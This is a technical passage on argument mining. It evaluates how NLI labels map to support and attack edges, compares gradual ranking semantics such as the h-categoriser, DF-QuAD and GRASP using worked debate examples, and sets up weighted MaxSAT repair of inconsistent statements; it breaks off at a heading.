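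Some attacks target the inference from one statement to another, which argumentation researchers call an undercut. For example, someone in the phone debate might reply that the braking tests used a kind of handset nobody owns any more. This weakens the inference from the test results to the claim that phones are a hazard, but it contradicts neither statement, so a model that compares the reply with either one alone has no contradiction to find.

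A perfect NLI classifier would therefore miss 109 of the 320 edges, or 34%. It would probably miss more if it followed the stricter convention of the Stanford corpus, since a committee's opinion doesn't make it *definitely* true that coca is a narcotic.

Coverage is also worse for arguments that do not answer each other directly. Cabrio and Villata's annotators checked the pairs produced by the four rules that derive additional attacks from supports. Of the 232 mediated attacks they accepted as real, only 84 (36%) were contradictions, compared with 67 of 112 (60%) for the other three kinds combined. The result for mediated attacks is clearly out of line with Cabrio and Villata's first study, although they describe the results as consistent with it. A builder who scores every pair in a debate will meet many indirect pairs.

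### Which text is the premise

Entailment runs from premise to hypothesis and support runs from supporter to supported, so the supporter should be the premise. In Debatepedia, the newer text is therefore the premise, and the text it responds to is the hypothesis. For example, "People should be at liberty to treat their bodies how they want to" entails "Individuals should be free to use marijuana" by the annotators' standard. The reverse entailment does not hold, since one can favour legal marijuana without accepting such a general liberty. A graph builder who always uses the main claim as the premise will miss many supports like this one.

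Scoring both orders and keeping any entailment found creates a different problem. Support edges can point the wrong way, because evidence for a generalisation often follows from it. For example, "Phone calls slow every driver's braking" entails that the drivers in a particular test braked more slowly during calls. The test result supports the generalisation, but a rule that gives each support edge the direction of its entailment would draw the edge from the generalisation to the test result.

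Since contradiction has no direction, scoring both orders of a pair and drawing an edge for each will turn most contradictions into mutual attacks. Both arguments then drop out of the grounded extension, as in the Nixon example, unless another argument defends one of them. Replies on Debatepedia avoid this because posting order gives each attack a direction, but statements collected from separate documents have no such order.

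Another option is to identify the claims and premises first and draw edges only from premise to claim. Lenz, Sahitaj and colleagues (2020) built such a system for English and German texts in *Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs*. Their classifier for distinguishing claims from premises had an accuracy of 0.52 on English essays, so it was an unreliable way to determine the direction of edges.

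### What to do with neutral pairs

Neutral pairs include unrelated remarks as well as the supports and attacks that NLI misses. Someone building a graph can leave these pairs unconnected or treat them all as attacks or all as supports. The table shows how each choice would affect the 320 Debatepedia pairs if the classifier reproduced the annotators' labels exactly.

| Neutral pairs become | Correct edges | Edges with the wrong sign | Missing edges |
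| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edge | 211 | 0 | 109 |
| Attacks | 251 | 69 | 0 |
| Supports | 280 | 40 | 0 |

The last two choices look good only because every pair in this dataset has an edge. Treating neutral pairs as attacks across all 110 ordered pairs of the phone debate, instead of only the 10 that Cabrio and Villata scored, would produce dozens of attacks between barely related arguments.

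Cabrio and Villata's original system used two-way textual entailment, which returns only "entailment" or "non-entailment", and turned every non-entailment into an attack. In *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks for Text Exploration* (2016), they criticise this because non-entailment covers unrelated texts as well as contradictory ones. They propose keeping entailment and non-entailment as positive and negative links, without calling the negative links attacks, and giving each statement its own acceptance condition. One of their conditions accepts a statement if at least one accepted statement entails it and no accepted statement has a negative link to it. Statements with no incoming links are accepted automatically.

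Their marijuana example shows how this works:

1. Nothing links to the argument that people should be at liberty to treat their bodies as they want, or to the argument that they should be at liberty to suffer for a poor choice. Both are accepted.
2. The argument about suffering for a poor choice does not entail the argument that the state may protect people from harming themselves. This gives a negative link, so the argument for state protection is rejected.
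3. The claim that people should be free to use marijuana has a negative link from the argument for state protection, which is rejected, and a positive link from the argument about treating one's body freely. It is accepted.

The negative link in step 2 has the same effect as an attack. The annotators had labelled that pair "unknown", and the result is sensible only because the two arguments happen to conflict. An accepted remark about the price of marijuana would also have led to the rejection of the argument for state protection. So the new framework drops the term "attack", but most of the problem remains under this condition. A classifier with a separate neutral label would do more to solve it.

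BIUTEE, the entailment system in that paper, made the opposite kind of error. It transforms the premise into the hypothesis step by step and scores how plausible the transformation is. On 100 Debatepedia test pairs, it found 94% of the entailments, but only 66% of the pairs it labelled as entailments were correct. About a third of the support edges in the resulting graphs would therefore be wrong. Its overall accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.58 for a baseline that counts word edits.

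### Defaulting to support

Lenz and colleagues made support the default. Their classifier has only two labels, support and attack, and the system draws a support edge whenever the classifier's probability falls below a threshold. They tried several thresholds on ten German texts about education policy and measured how many relations had the correct sign. With a threshold of 0.5, which leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, 46.0% were correct. The figure rose to 84.5% at 0.7 and to 93.7% at 1.0, where the system ignores the classifier and labels every relation as support.

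This result reflects the texts, in which nearly all relations were supports. On English persuasive essays, the best threshold was 0.9, and supports dominate there too, making up 4,841 of the corpus's 5,338 relations (91%). Tuning a threshold for accuracy on such data produces a system that hardly ever finds an attack. In Dung's framework, a graph without attacks accepts every argument, so a system with 93.7% correct signs can be useless for deciding a dispute. It would be better to report precision and recall for attacks separately.

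Deciding which statements to connect was harder still. Even when Lenz and colleagues supplied the human segmentation and the correct central claim, their best method for the German texts reproduced only 44.9% of the human edges. That method simply attached every other statement to the central claim. A method that chose edges by the classifier's probabilities managed 29.6%. This is unsurprising, because a classifier that knows only support and attack estimates which of the two a relation is, on the assumption that there is one. It can be confident about the sign for two statements that nobody would connect. (Human annotators also disagree considerably about edges, so a mismatch with one human graph is not always an error.)

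### Thresholds and weights

Building a graph by scoring every pair requires a very low rate of false edges. Suppose a debate has 100 arguments and 100 real edges among its 9,900 ordered pairs. If the scorer wrongly draws an edge for 2% of the unconnected pairs, it adds 196 false edges, nearly twice the number of real ones. Raising the threshold removes some of these, but it also removes real edges, starting with supports that fall short of entailment, because their entailment scores are low.

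Keeping the scores as weights avoids the sharp cut. For their 2016 system, Cabrio and Villata rescaled BIUTEE's output to run from $-1$, for confident non-entailment, to 1, for confident entailment, with uncertain pairs near 0. Under the acceptance condition described above, only the sign matters, so a pair at $-0.02$ blocks acceptance as effectively as one at $-0.95$. Their other condition accepts a statement if

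$$\max v^+ - |\max v^-| > k$$

where $\max v^+$ is the strongest positive weight on its incoming links, $\max v^-$ is the strongest negative one and $k$ is a threshold. Uncertain links then have little effect. However, a statement with five good supporters does no better than a statement with one, and a single confident mistake can decide the result.

A weight near 0 on this scale can mean that the system is unsure, but a builder may easily read it as a weak relation. The split votes among NLI annotators showed that uncertainty and a weak relation are different, and rescaling the output doesn't separate them.

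### Training on argument pairs

Since support and entailment differ, one could train a classifier directly on examples of support and attack. This removes the need to map entailment and contradiction to edges, but the classifier depends on what each dataset's builders counted as support. In one dataset of public comments on debt collection, the observation that people spend Sundays with friends and family supports "i do not conduct business on sundays". In a dataset that includes product reviews, praise for one phone's screen attacks the claim that a rival phone is the best on the market. A third dataset pairs each comment with only a topic, such as marijuana legalisation.

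Cocarascu, Cabrio and colleagues (2020), in *A Dataset Independent Set of Baselines for Relation Prediction in Argument Mining*, measured how well such classifiers carry over between ten datasets by training several neural networks on one or two and testing them on the others. Their metric was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and supports, each of which combines precision and recall. The best network scored 0.5445 after training on essays and web content, and the best version with BERT scored 0.537. Guessing by coin flip on a balanced dataset would score about 0.5.

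An earlier classifier trained and tested on the Nixon–Kennedy debates of 1960 had an F1 of 0.77 for attacks and 0.75 for supports. The best transferred network got 0.45 and 0.56 on the same debates. The methods differ, so not all of the drop comes from the change of dataset, but anyone working with a new kind of debate should expect scores closer to the second pair unless they have labelled examples from it. Models have improved greatly since 2020, and a recent language model trained on the same data would probably transfer better, but the inconsistent definitions of support would remain.

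Cocarascu and colleagues also gave their networks an NLI model's label as an input, alongside measures of sentiment and syntax, but the label helped little. Syntactic features, which include word counts, pronouns and modal verbs, contributed the most, and the best network used only these and word embeddings. This is a little worrying because the number of pronouns in a comment has no obvious bearing on whether it supports another one. The NLI model was an early one, so we can't infer much from this result about how useful a current model's label would be.

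These classifiers have no neutral class either. They can suit a platform where the reply structure already shows which posts are related, but an unordered set of arguments requires a separate step to find the related pairs.

### Adding context and other relations

A reply may not make sense without earlier posts. For example, "That would make it worse" could support or attack a claim, depending on what "that" and "it" refer to. *GraphNLI* (2022), by Agarwal, Joglekar and colleagues, uses a model that walks from the reply up the thread towards the opening claim and combines representations of the posts along the way with that of the reply. The model then predicts whether the reply supports or attacks the post it answers. The method requires a threaded discussion, and despite its name, the model learns support and attack relations rather than the three NLI labels.

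Jo, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes*, instead break support and attack into several kinds of relation. NLI covers one of these, factual consistency. The others are sentiment (whether two statements take the same attitude to something), causal relations (whether one thing brings about or prevents another) and normative relations (whether a consequence speaks for or against an action). These help with pairs that the simple mapping misses. The two opinions about chewing coca do not contradict each other, but one is favourable to coca and the other unfavourable, which is a reason to draw an attack edge. Sentiment can also mislead, because two people may both dislike a policy for reasons that undermine each other.

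### Supplying the missing premise

Often a support falls short of entailment because the speaker has left out a premise. "Landfills produce a lot of odour" does not by itself entail "landfills are bad for handling our trash", but it comes much closer once someone adds that odour is a harm to the environment. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, tried to automate this repair. Their pipeline works as follows:

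1. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, writes one or more premises linking the two texts.
2. A parser breaks each text into small relations, such as who performs an action or where it happens, and a program turns these into logical formulas.
3. An embedding model matches relations in the claim with similar ones in the premises, so that a tiger "walking" can match a tiger "moving".
4. An NLI model checks the matched relations for contradiction.
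5. A logic solver tests whether the premises entail the claim, contradict it or do neither.

They tested it on 420 pairs from a corpus of short argumentative texts, with equal numbers of entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs. The first two labels came from the corpus's supports and attacks, so the test still treats support as entailment and attack as contradiction. The pipeline's accuracy was 0.426 without added premises, 0.512 with one added premise and 0.555 with a chain of four, where chance is 0.333. The share of contradictions found rose from 0.31 to 0.52 with longer chains.

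Feng and Hunter gave the language model the correct label and asked for premises that would justify it, so these figures measure how often the pipeline can verify an explanation written for a known answer, not how well it would label new pairs. It recovered the known answer only a little more than half the time. The neutral pairs got no added premises. The NLI model had also already classified them as neutral with at least 99% confidence, so they were probably easier than the neutral pairs in a real debate.

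To use the method on unlabelled pairs, a builder could ask a language model for the best premises for entailment and the best for contradiction, then judge which set is more plausible. The result would depend mostly on that judgement, because a language model can invent premises to connect nearly any two statements. For example, the premise that odour shows the waste is decomposing properly could also make "landfills produce odour" support "landfills are good for handling our trash".

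Applying NLI to fragments also brings back the problem of deciding whether two texts describe the same event. In Feng and Hunter's example, one text has a tiger walking in a cage and the other has the tiger sleeping in it. The NLI model gives the two actions a contradiction score of 85 out of 100, which is reasonable if both texts describe the same moment. But it also gives the location fragments a score of 82, although a tiger can walk and sleep in the same cage.

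### Asking a language model for attacks directly

A prompted LLM scorer can skip the mapping by directly scoring the relation that the graph needs. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) do this to rank debate arguments. They prompt the model to rate how strongly argument A "attacks or undermines" argument B on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means direct contradiction or strong refutation, and 0 means that A is supportive or unrelated. This prompt fixes the direction of the relation and allows for attacks without contradiction, but it cannot produce support edges.

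Misra and colleagues checked the scores against human writing from iDebate, a site that pairs each point for or against a motion with a counterpoint. On a page about migrant workers' rights, for example, one point is that migrants face a growing human rights problem and need international protection. Its counterpoint is that migration is a broader policy problem and not mainly one of migrants' rights. The counterpoint clearly attacks the point, though a strict NLI annotator might mark the pair neutral.

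The check covered 12 pages with 304 arguments, forming 152 pairs of point and counterpoint. Six language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2-chat, scored the attacks. The results, averaged over the six, were:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Mean score, true counterpoint to its point | 0.756 |
| Mean score, other arguments to the same point | 0.382 |
| AUC | 0.829 |
| True counterpoint ranked first among attackers | 23.1% |
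| True counterpoint in the top three | 49.3% |
| True counterpoint in the top five | 67.4% |

The AUC is the probability that a true counterpoint scores higher than another argument aimed at the same point, with ties counting as half. All six models gave the true counterpoints a higher average score than the other arguments. An average page has about 25 arguments, so random ordering would put the true counterpoint first about 4% of the time.

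Some of the other arguments may be real attacks too, which would make the scorers look worse than they are. On a page with $m$ pairs, each point has $2m - 2$ possible attackers besides its own counterpoint, and half of them argue for the opposite side of the motion. An opposing point about the cost of a policy may well undermine a point about its benefits, but it counts as a non-attack because the editors didn't pair the two.

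From the same count, we can work out how much of the result could come from merely recognising sides. A scorer that gave 1 to every argument from the opposite side and 0 to every argument from the same side would get an AUC of 0.75, because the true counterpoint would score higher than half of the comparison arguments and tie with the rest. With ties broken at random, this scorer would rank the true counterpoint first about 8% of the time and in the top five about 39% of the time. The language models did clearly better, so they must be using some information about the particular point under attack. But the AUC of 0.829 is less impressive compared with 0.75 than with the usual chance level of 0.5.

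If a builder keeps all the scores as weights, the average of 0.382 is a concern because it adds up across many arguments. A typical point on these pages has one true counterpoint, which contributes 0.756, and about 23 other possible attackers, which together contribute roughly 8.9. The counterpoint that a human editor chose as the direct answer supplies only about 8% of the incoming attack. The editors' pairings don't show how many of the other arguments people would accept as attacks, so they can't settle whether the remaining 92% is mostly noise or mostly real opposition. Having annotators label a sample of the unpaired arguments would settle it.

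## How arguments are ranked from the graph

A gradual semantics computes a strength for each argument, and sorting by strength gives a ranking that depends on the semantics chosen. In the phone debate, one common semantics ranks the claim that phones are a public hazard (A1) below the argument that late drivers should apologise on arrival (A4), while another ranks it above. The graph has only three edges: A2 supports A1, A3 attacks A1, and A4 attacks A3.

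### The h-categoriser

The h-categoriser uses attacks and ignores supports. The strength of argument $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i w_{ij} s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of attacker $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its attack on $j$. An argument with no attackers has a strength of 1, and more or stronger attacks bring the strength closer to 0. With all weights set to 1, the calculation for the phone debate runs as follows:

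1. Nothing attacks A4, so its strength is 1.
2. A4 is the only attacker of A3, so A3 gets $1/(1+1) = 0.5$.
3. A3 is the only attacker of A1, so A1 gets $1/(1+0.5) \approx 0.67$.

A2 also has a strength of 1, but its support does not raise A1's strength. A4's defence does, because without it A3 would have a strength of 1 and A1 would drop to 0.5.

The weights let a builder use an edge scorer's output without a cut-off. If A3's attack had a weight of 0.41, the contradiction probability in the earlier softmax example, A1's strength would be 0.83.

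If a cycle has no unattacked argument to start from, a program can give every argument a strength of 1 and apply the formula repeatedly until the strengths stop changing. The two arguments about whether Nixon was a pacifist both settle at about 0.62.

In their paper on GRASP, Misra and colleagues use the name "H-categorizer" for a simpler, one-step formula, which serves as one of their baselines:

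$$s_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i w_{ij}}$$

This version leaves out the attackers' strengths. A1 and A3 both get 0.5, since each has one attacker with a weight of 1, and A4's reply does not change A1's score. The paper's results for the "H-categorizer" are therefore weak evidence about the recursive rule.

### DF-QuAD

DF-QuAD adds supports and base scores. It first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers into one number, $v_a$, and those of its supporters into another, $v_s$:

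$$v_a = 1 - \prod_{i \text{ attacks } j} (1 - s_i), \qquad v_s = 1 - \prod_{i \text{ supports } j} (1 - s_i)$$

Either number is 0 if there are no such arguments. The strength then moves from the base score $\tau_j$ towards 0 or 1, depending on which is larger:

$$s_j = \begin{cases} \tau_j - \tau_j (v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \ge v_s \\ \tau_j + (1 - \tau_j)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a \end{cases}$$

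Suppose every argument in the phone debate has a base score of 0.5. Nothing attacks or supports A2 or A4, so both stay at 0.5. A3 has $v_a = 0.5$ and no supporters, so its strength is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. For A1, $v_a = 0.25$ and $v_s = 0.5$, so its strength is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$. Without A2's support, it would be 0.375.

DF-QuAD has a weakness in large debates. Because $v_a$ and $v_s$ can't exceed 1, each further argument counts for less. Two supporters and one attacker, all of strength 0.5, raise a claim's score from a base of 0.5 to 0.625. Ten supporters and five attackers of the same strength raise it only to 0.515, because $v_a$ and $v_s$ are then both close to 1. A claim with dozens of arguments on each side will hardly move from its base score.

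The Quadratic Energy semantics, which *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* uses as its example, avoids this by adding strengths. If $\alpha$ is the total strength of the supporters minus that of the attackers, the argument moves a fraction $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$ of the way from its base score to 1, or to 0 if $\alpha$ is negative. The claim with two supporters and one attacker gets 0.60, and the one with ten supporters and five attackers gets 0.93. In the phone debate, this rule ranks the arguments in the same order as DF-QuAD but puts A1 at 0.505, barely above its base score.

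### GRASP

GRASP takes the h-categoriser and adds a reward for being defended:

$$s_j = \frac{1 + \beta d_j}{1 + \alpha a_j}, \qquad a_j = \sum_i w_{ij} s_i, \qquad d_j = \sum_k D_{kj} s_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the total attack on $j$, the same sum as in the h-categoriser, and $d_j$ is its total defence, where $D_{kj}$ measures how strongly $k$ defends $j$. Misra and colleagues compute it from two-step attacks:

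$$D_{kj} = \sum_i w_{ki} w_{ij}$$

An argument $k$ defends $j$ if $k$ attacks an argument that attacks $j$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the recursive h-categoriser. The method has no base scores. Its name stands for Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation, but the main experiments use no support edges.

Those experiments used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$. In the phone debate, A4 still gets 1 and A3 still gets 0.5. A4 defends A1 with a weight of $1 \times 1 = 1$, so A1 gets $(1 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.5) \approx 1.07$.

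| Argument | h-categoriser | DF-QuAD, base scores 0.5 | GRASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, phones are a hazard | 0.67 | 0.625 | 1.07 |
| A2, braking tests | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A3, calls calm drivers | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A4, apologise on arrival | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The scales differ, so only the order within each column is comparable. DF-QuAD and GRASP both rank A1 first, DF-QuAD because the braking tests support it and GRASP because A4 defends it against A3's attack. If nothing had attacked A1, its GRASP score would be 1, which is lower than its current score.

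This happens because GRASP counts A4's defence twice. A4 shrinks the denominator by weakening A3, and it also adds to the numerator. A second unattacked reply to A3 would raise A1's score to 1.65. Someone could therefore promote a claim by posting a weak objection to it along with several rebuttals, which is a problem for any system that optimises the score.

Misra and colleagues list conditions that a ranking should meet. One is that a defended argument should outrank an attacker that others have countered, which here means A1 should rank above A3. GRASP and the recursive h-categoriser both satisfy this condition. The one-step version does not, because it gives A1 and A3 the same score. Another condition is that unattacked arguments should not rank below attacked ones. GRASP violates this condition in the phone debate by ranking A1 above A4, and would do so for any $\beta$ above 0.5.

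In tests on small artificial graphs, GRASP broke only 0.3% of the conditions, so those tests probably included few pairs like A1 and A4, or used a lower $\beta$. The one-step h-categoriser broke 22.8%. GRASP with $\beta = 0$, which is essentially the recursive h-categoriser, broke 7.1%, so most of GRASP's lead over the "H-categorizer" comes from using the one-step formula for that baseline.

GRASP also handles cycles by repeated updating, with each new score made up of 90% of the formula's output and 10% of the old score. Misra and colleagues prove that the scores settle on a unique answer if $\alpha$ is at most $1/(4\|W\|_1)$, where $\|W\|_1$ is the largest total weight of attacks on any one argument, and if $\beta$ meets the same kind of limit for $D$. Their experiments fall well outside this guarantee. In one debate, on breaking up technology monopolies, an argument had 12 attackers with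 an average weight of 0.64, for a total of 7.68. The guarantee would require an $\alpha$ of at most 0.033, but they used 1. Because the limit covers the worst case, scores can still settle when it is exceeded, and they did on all of the artificial graphs, but anyone using GRASP on a new graph should check that they do.

### Where base scores come from

DF-QuAD's results depend heavily on the base scores. In the phone debate, lowering A2's base score from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces A1's final score from 0.625 to 0.475. Giving every argument a base score of 0.5 avoids judging them one by one, but it treats a set of braking tests and a remark about apologising as equally credible.

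Argumentative LLMs get base scores from a language model. These systems decide whether a claim is true in four steps:

1. A language model writes arguments for and against the claim, and sometimes further arguments for and against those.
2. A language model gives each argument a base score.
3. A gradual semantics, usually DF-QuAD, computes the strength of the claim.
4. The system predicts "true" if the strength is at least 0.5.

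These systems do not need an edge scorer because the model generates each argument as an attack or a support. Errors can instead arise when the model generates the arguments, because a text generated as an attack may not undermine anything.

The simplest way to get a base score is to prompt the model for a confidence score for the argument. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that does this and lets users change the scores. For example, a user assessing the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030 may think one piece of evidence is scored too high. The user can lower its score with a slider or add an argument against it, and the application recomputes the strength of the claim.

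Another option is to have a separate model do the scoring. In *MArgE* (2025), Ng, Jiang and colleagues had three small open models write the arguments and GPT-4o mini rate them for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. It chose from seven labels, which a fixed table converted into numbers. They tried giving the claim itself a base score of 0.5 and, alternatively, having GPT-4o mini rate its truth. Each of the three test sets had 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows accuracy with one layer of arguments:

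| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments rated, claim fixed at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| Arguments and claim rated | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o mini asked directly | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |

Rating the claim made by far the biggest difference to accuracy, about 13 points on average across all the configurations Ng and colleagues tried. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from GPT-4o mini's own rating of the claim. Compared with asking GPT-4o mini directly, using the arguments raised accuracy by 3.5 points on misconceptions, barely changed it on multi-step reasoning and lowered it by 4.5 points on medicine. Ng and colleagues suspect that the small models lacked the specialist knowledge to write good medical arguments.

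*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* instead adjusts the prompted scores using the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated while extracting the arguments. These probabilities depend partly on how predictable the wording is, so a familiar slogan might get a higher base score than an unusual but well-supported point.

### Agreement between judges

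Misra and colleagues developed GRASP because language models disagree when asked to rank a whole debate. They hypothesized that rankings computed from attack scores would be more consistent.

They tested this on 300 machine-written debates about 50 motions. In each of 50 debates, models wrote 40 arguments independently of one another. In each of the other 250, a model argued both sides over ten turns, producing 20 arguments. Six language models acted as judges. Each ranked the arguments directly and also scored every ordered pair with the attack prompt that Misra and colleagues checked on iDebate. GRASP then computed a ranking from each judge's scores.

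They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of argument pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its value is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | $\tau$, independent arguments | $\tau$, multi-turn debates | Overlap in top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct ranking | 0.337 | 0.309 | 39% and 41% |
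| Direct ranking with a definition of strength | 0.393 | 0.064 | 21% and 25% |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 | 51% and 49% |

Two judges disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of arguments in three with direct ranking, but fewer than one in five with GRASP. Telling the judges to rank arguments by how well others had answered the attacks on them slightly improved agreement on independent arguments but sharply reduced it in the multi-turn debates.

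The improvement at the top of the ranking is smaller. A platform that displayed the three strongest arguments would still replace about half of them if it switched judges. GRASP also needs 1,560 pair scores for a debate with 40 arguments, while direct ranking takes a single prompt.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Agreement between judges does not show that a ranking is good, and GRASP's high agreement has a fairly simple explanation. Its rankings have a correlation of about $-0.96$ with the total weight of the attacks on each argument, so sorting the arguments by that total would give nearly the same ranking. For the direct rankings, this correlation is close to zero.

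One GRASP variant scales all the weights down so far that the attackers' strengths and the defence term barely matter. Its rankings match the order of total attack almost perfectly, with correlations of $-1.000$ and $-0.998$, yet the judges still reach a $\tau$ of 0.604 on independent arguments and 0.607 in multi-turn debates. The full method therefore adds only about 0.02 to $\tau$. Most of the gain probably comes from adding up many pair scores, which lets random errors partly cancel. Errors that all six judges share do not cancel, and language models trained on similar text may share many of them.

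Agreement also isn't enough to choose a formula. Setting $\beta = 0.25$ gave almost exactly the same agreement as the main setting of $\beta = 0.6$. But in the phone debate, the lower value gives A1 a strength of 0.83, which moves it from above A4 to below it.

One example from the paper shows how judges could agree on a questionable ranking. The motion is to give younger voters more weight in elections, and the argument is that secure blockchain platforms could prevent tampering. GRASP ranked this argument in the top three of 40 with all six judges. When ranking directly, the same judges put it between 17th and 39th. Misra and colleagues take this as GRASP identifying a structurally important argument. It seems more likely that the argument scores well because it is beside the point. Whether the technology works has little to do with whether young people should have more influence, so the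 other arguments hardly conflict with it. In GPT-5.2-chat's graph, its 17 attackers have an average weight of only 0.17.

### Ranking from the text alone

If a language model could work out the structure of a debate itself, there would be less need for a separate graph. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this on debates for which Cabrio and Villata had already published argument graphs. These were 19 Debatepedia debates, averaging 13 arguments, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. The reference rankings came from QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, with a base score of 0.5 for every argument. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were given only the numbered arguments in their original order and asked to rank them.

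| Prompt | Average $\tau$, Debatepedia | Average $\tau$, *Twelve Angry Men* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| With three worked examples | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with three worked examples | 0.42 | 0.26 |

When the models were given only instructions, their rankings were close to random. The best prompt asked the models to list the attacks and supports before ranking, and GPT-4o reached 0.50 with it on Debatepedia. Short debates were easier, with the same prompt averaging 0.35 on the act with 11 arguments and 0.25 on the act with 39.

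The models also relied on the order of the conversation. Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments without changing the graph, so the correct ranking stayed the same. With the best prompt, Llama 3 70B's $\tau$ fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on Debatepedia and from 0.25 to 0.14 on the play.

These models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. A perfect score is also hard to reach on this test. When base scores are equal, all arguments with no attackers or supporters have the same strength, so any order a model gives them is arbitrary.

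When the models listed edges on Debatepedia, their F1 score was 0.31 without worked examples and 0.71 with three. A short program can then apply QuAD to the listed edges without error, so there is little reason to have the model do it. Wrong or missing edges would still affect the result.

### What a high rank means

An argument ranks high if it faces little attack in the graph or if other arguments weaken its attackers. In DF-QuAD, strong supporters or a high base score can also raise its rank. Misra and colleagues call an argument structurally sufficient if each of its attackers also has an attacker in the graph. Unposted objections don't count, so an unchallenged false claim is structurally sufficient and gets the h-categoriser's maximum strength of 1.

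This yes-or-no definition is lenient even about objections in the graph, because it counts a reply to an attacker when that reply is itself defeated. If someone posts an unanswerable refutation of A4, Dung's rule accepts A3 and rejects A1, but A1 is still structurally sufficient because A4 still attacks A3. The numerical rules handle this better. The h-categoriser would give A3 a strength of 0.67 and A1 a strength of 0.60.

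Strength can be evidence of truth if the base scores or the choice of arguments carry information about truth. In Ng and colleagues' experiment, fixing the claim's base score at 0.5 still gave 71.5% accuracy on common misconceptions, where guessing gives 50%. But GPT-4o mini had rated the factuality of the arguments, so the result does not show that attacks and supports alone can identify true claims.

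Structural strength also seems to predict persuasion poorly. Misra and colleagues took 6,967 online debates in which people had voted for the more convincing side. They used contradiction probabilities from RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, as attack weights, and predicted that the side with the higher total strength would win. On the 5,717 held-out debates, GRASP was right 49.3% of the time, and the correlation between strength difference and vote margin was $-0.009$. Always picking the side opposing the motion would probably have done better, since that side won 59% of all 6,967 debates.

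Misra and colleagues conclude that structural strength and persuasiveness differ. That is plausible, but this test is weak evidence for it because the edges came from an NLI classifier, not from the six judges in their main experiment. If the classifier's contradictions matched real attacks poorly, that alone could have made the predictions fail.

Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes (2022), in *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks*, avoid this problem by starting from annotated graphs. They used 29 jury-scored debates from a Catalan university tournament and predicted that the side with more accepted arguments would win. The weighted F1 score was 0.53 with preferred extensions and 0.48 with a looser rule that only requires that the accepted arguments do not attack one another. Random guessing scored 0.55. Each test set had only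 six debates, so the tests could have missed a modest relationship. A close match would be surprising in any case, since juries also consider qualities such as fluency, which a graph of attacks and supports does not record.

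## Detecting and repairing inconsistency in a set of statements

When the statements in a set cannot all be true, someone has to decide which to give up. The statements might be a language model's answers, passages from several documents, or posts in a debate. The usual procedure is to score every pair with an NLI model, mark the pairs whose contradiction score passes a threshold, and choose which statements to keep.

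An acceptance semantics makes a similar choice, but if two statements simply contradict each other, the graph gives no reason to prefer either. Repair methods therefore weight each statement, usually by the confidence of the model that produced it.

### Repair as a weighted constraint problem

The choice is an instance of weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability). Each constraint has a weight, and a solver searches for the assignment of true or false to every statement that minimizes the total weight of violated constraints. The constraints are soft, meaning that an assignment may violate some of them.

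Let $z_i$ be 1 if the solver keeps statement $i$ and 0 if it rejects it. Let $w_i$ be the statement's confidence weight, $e_{ij}$ the score for $i$ entailing $j$, and $c_{ij}$ the score for $i$ and $j$ contradicting each other. The solver minimises

$$\sum_i w_i (1 - z_i) + \sum_{i \to j} e_{ij}\, z_i (1 - z_j) + \sum_{i < j} c_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

The first sum penalizes rejecting statements, the second penalizes keeping a statement while rejecting a statement it entails, and the third penalizes keeping two statements that contradict each other.

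Here is an invented example with three statements:

- **Daily**: the museum is open every day (weight 0.6).
- **Monday**: the museum is open on Mondays (weight 0.6).
- **Closed**: the museum is closed on Mondays (weight 0.9).

Daily entails Monday with a score of 0.8, and Closed contradicts each of the others with a score of 0.9. There are eight possible assignments:

| Kept | Cost of rejections | Cost of violated relations | Total |
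| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Daily and Monday | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** |
| Daily and Closed | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Monday and Closed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Daily | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Monday | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Closed | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| None | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |

The solver keeps Daily and Monday and rejects Closed. Closed has the highest confidence of the three, but the other two together outweigh it. This is reasonable if Daily and Monday come from independent sources, but Daily entails Monday, so a single source may well have supplied both. Adding paraphrases of a statement to the set would inflate its weight in the same way.

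### BeliefBank

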